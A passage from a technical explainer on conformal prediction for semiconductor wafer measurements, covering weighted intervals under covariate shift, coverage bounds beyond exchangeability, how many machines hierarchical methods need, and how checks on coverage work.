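Because coverage is an average over inputs, it can fall when the mix of inputs changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes two groups of inputs, one with much smaller errors than the other. Suppose errors are below 1 nanometre for an easy recipe and spread evenly between 1 and 5 nanometres for a hard one. If 90% of calibration wafers follow the easy recipe, the 90% interval is about ± 1 nanometre. If the new product uses both recipes equally often, that interval contains only about half the outcomes.

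Tibshirani and colleagues corrected this by weighting each calibration error by the importance weight w(x) from the theory section. They treated the new item's unknown error as infinite and gave it weight w(x) too. In the example, each hard calibration wafer gets a weight of 5 and each easy one 0.56, which widens the interval to about ± 4.2 nanometres and restores 90% coverage. The interval would shrink if the new product used the easy recipe more often, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.

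Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a covariate shift by resampling the test data with known probabilities, and repeated the experiment over 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals had an average coverage of 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because the weights reduce the effective sample size. A factory would have to estimate the weights, which adds error that these figures don't include.

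The guarantee also requires the calibration data to cover every input that can occur in the target. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on making the method practical, states the same condition. When the data barely meet this condition, the intervals become useless. In the earlier example of a single normally distributed input that shifts by three standard deviations, a 90% interval is infinite whenever the new wafer has more than a tenth of the total weight. Even with 10,000 calibration wafers, this happens for roughly a fifth of the target wafers.

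In the Arrhenius example, the training runs all have a true weight of zero for a recipe at 420 K, so the interval is infinite. That is at least a correct warning, whereas estimated weights could give a finite interval with no valid guarantee. Weighting also cannot correct for the second chamber's thermometer, which causes a conditional shift.

### How much coverage a change can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a guarantee that holds for any kind of shift:

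coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ vᵢdᵢ

Here vᵢ is calibration item i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of all the errors before and after that item is swapped with the new one. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the items are independent and t is the total variation distance between the distributions of a calibration item's error and the new item's error, dᵢ is at most 2t − t².

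Suppose a model's errors on an old machine are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and a new machine adds a constant offset of s. For the absolute errors, t is 0.21. With a large calibration set, the bound guarantees that intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes will cover at least 53%. They actually cover 74%, so the bound is cautious. The engineer also couldn't have calculated it in advance, because t depends on errors not yet measured on the new machine. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningless when the distance is large, and that without further assumptions nobody can know beforehand whether coverage will be too low or too high.

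The bound is more useful for gradual drift. An engineer can give older wafers less weight, for example by multiplying the weight by 0.99 for each wafer further back. Barber and colleagues used weights fixed in advance in this way on Australian electricity data. The coverage of ordinary intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it. But a 90% interval is finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least nine times the new item's weight. A factor of 0.9 or less can never achieve this, so the method can't follow very rapid changes.

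### How many machines an interval needs

A new machine poses a different problem, because wafers from one machine share its peculiarities and are not exchangeable with wafers from another. The machines themselves may be exchangeable, though, if the new one is simply another of the same kind. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed drawing one observation at random from each group. For a factory, this means one error from each past machine. With K machines, the new machine's error is equally likely to have any of K + 1 ranks. The position ⌈(1 − α)(K + 1)⌉ must not exceed K, or the interval is infinite, so

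K ≥ 1/α − 1

A finite interval therefore needs at least 9 machines for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Dunn and colleagues define the limiting case slightly differently, which adds one machine to each figure. Measuring more wafers on each machine doesn't reduce these numbers. Even with a million wafers from each of eight machines, there is a one-in-nine chance that a ninth machine has the largest error, and the data from the first eight put no upper limit on that error. The machines must also be separate from those used to fit the model.

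When only one wafer is drawn from each machine, the result depends on which wafers are drawn. When Dunn and colleagues repeated the draw on one simulated dataset with 100 groups, the lower end of the interval ranged from −3.7 to −1.2. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, avoided this by using every wafer and giving each machine the same total weight. They counted the new machine as one more machine with infinite errors. The minimum number of machines stays the same, and the intervals are very wide when the number of machines is close to that minimum.

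| Calibration machines | Highest coverage with a finite interval | Share of past errors that a 90% interval must contain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | No finite interval |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 50 | 98% | 92% |

With nine machines, the interval must be as wide as the largest error on any wafer from any machine, so one outlier wafer could determine its width.

Some methods give finite intervals with fewer machines, but with a weaker guarantee. One of Dunn and colleagues' methods averages the error distributions of the past groups and leaves out the infinite errors. Lee and colleagues proved that its coverage is at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1), which is 72% for a nominal 90% interval from four machines. In their simulation with ten calibration groups and an 80% target, this method's coverage was 76.6%. Their own method's coverage was 85.5%, with intervals about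 a quarter wider.

The guarantee also holds only on average across machines. If one machine in ten has a large offset, 90% intervals could contain nearly every outcome on the other nine and almost none on that one.

### Deliberately new chemistries and tools

Exchangeability is plausible for a tenth chamber of the same design, bought and maintained like the other nine. It is doubtful for a new tool generation or etch chemistry, which a factory chooses because it differs from the old ones. Suppose the model's error grew with each of nine tool generations because each made smaller features that were harder to predict. If the generations were exchangeable, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of the largest error, but if the trend continues, its error will be the largest and a 90% interval built from the first nine will not contain it.

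A hierarchical Bayesian model can give an interval from fewer machines by assuming a distribution for the differences between them. According to *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), conformal prediction for new groups needs stronger exchangeability assumptions than such a model. If machine offsets are normally distributed and the factory has measured four of them accurately, a 90% interval for the fifth is their average ± 2.6 sample standard deviations. But this calculation also assumes the fifth machine comes from the same distribution as the others, so it doesn't apply to a tool that is deliberately different.

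### What a few target measurements add

Measurements from the new machine can replace assumptions about the old ones. If an engineer already has a model and measures nine randomly chosen wafers from the new machine, ordinary conformal prediction gives a finite 90% interval for its other wafers. For this purpose, those nine wafers are as useful as any number of wafers from nine other machines. The guarantee requires only that the new machine doesn't drift between the measured wafers and the rest.

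*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines data from past groups with measurements from the new group. The method uses half of the new group's measurements to adjust the prediction towards that group's average outcome, and the other half as calibration data alongside the errors from past groups. Because some of the new group's errors are then known, the method puts less weight on an infinite error. To keep the groups exchangeable, it assumes that the new group will eventually have as many measurements as a randomly chosen past group.

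The 90% intervals were tested in a simulation and on the incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California, with 20 past groups each time.

| Measurements from the new group | Simulation: average width | Simulation: coverage | Incomes: average width | Incomes: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.2 | 92.4% | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 27.5 | 92.5% | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | 21.2 | 91.8% | $247,714 | 96.3% |
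| 20 | 13.6 | 89.3% | $174,906 | 93.8% |

Twenty measurements from the new group reduced the interval width by 60% in the simulation and by two thirds for incomes. Most of the reduction in the simulation came from adjusting the prediction; without that step, the width fell only to 26.7. With ten groups left for calibration, the simulated 95% intervals were infinite until the new group had 14 measurements.

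On the income data, Mallick and colleagues also calculated intervals from the 20 new measurements alone, and these intervals averaged $211,223 wide. This method used half of the measurements to fit a new model. A factory with a usable old model could use all 20 for calibration, so it might benefit less from data on past machines.

The way a factory chooses its measurements can undermine these guarantees. Mallick and colleagues assume that the number of measurements in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves, but engineers often measure a chamber more because it has problems. Han and colleagues measure wafers when the model is uncertain. This may be an efficient way to update the model, but it makes the measured wafers a biased sample. A factory that also wants valid intervals should measure some wafers at random.

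### Checking coverage on unseen machines

The real data in these studies of new groups came from a population survey (Mallick and colleagues) and a sleep deprivation study (Dunn and colleagues), not from factories. The results show that the methods can work on real groups, but not whether etch chambers or production runs are exchangeable. Amirabgir and colleagues did not measure how often an interval contained the outcome on unseen runs.

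Their released data would allow such a test, but 13 runs are too few to make it conclusive. Suppose someone withholds each run in turn and checks whether the model's interval contains the outcome for one random wafer from that run. If the 13 checks are independent, intervals that truly cover only 75% of outcomes would still have a one-in-three chance of passing at least 11 of them. A company would need 29 new machines or runs without a single miss to show with 95% confidence that coverage is above 90%.
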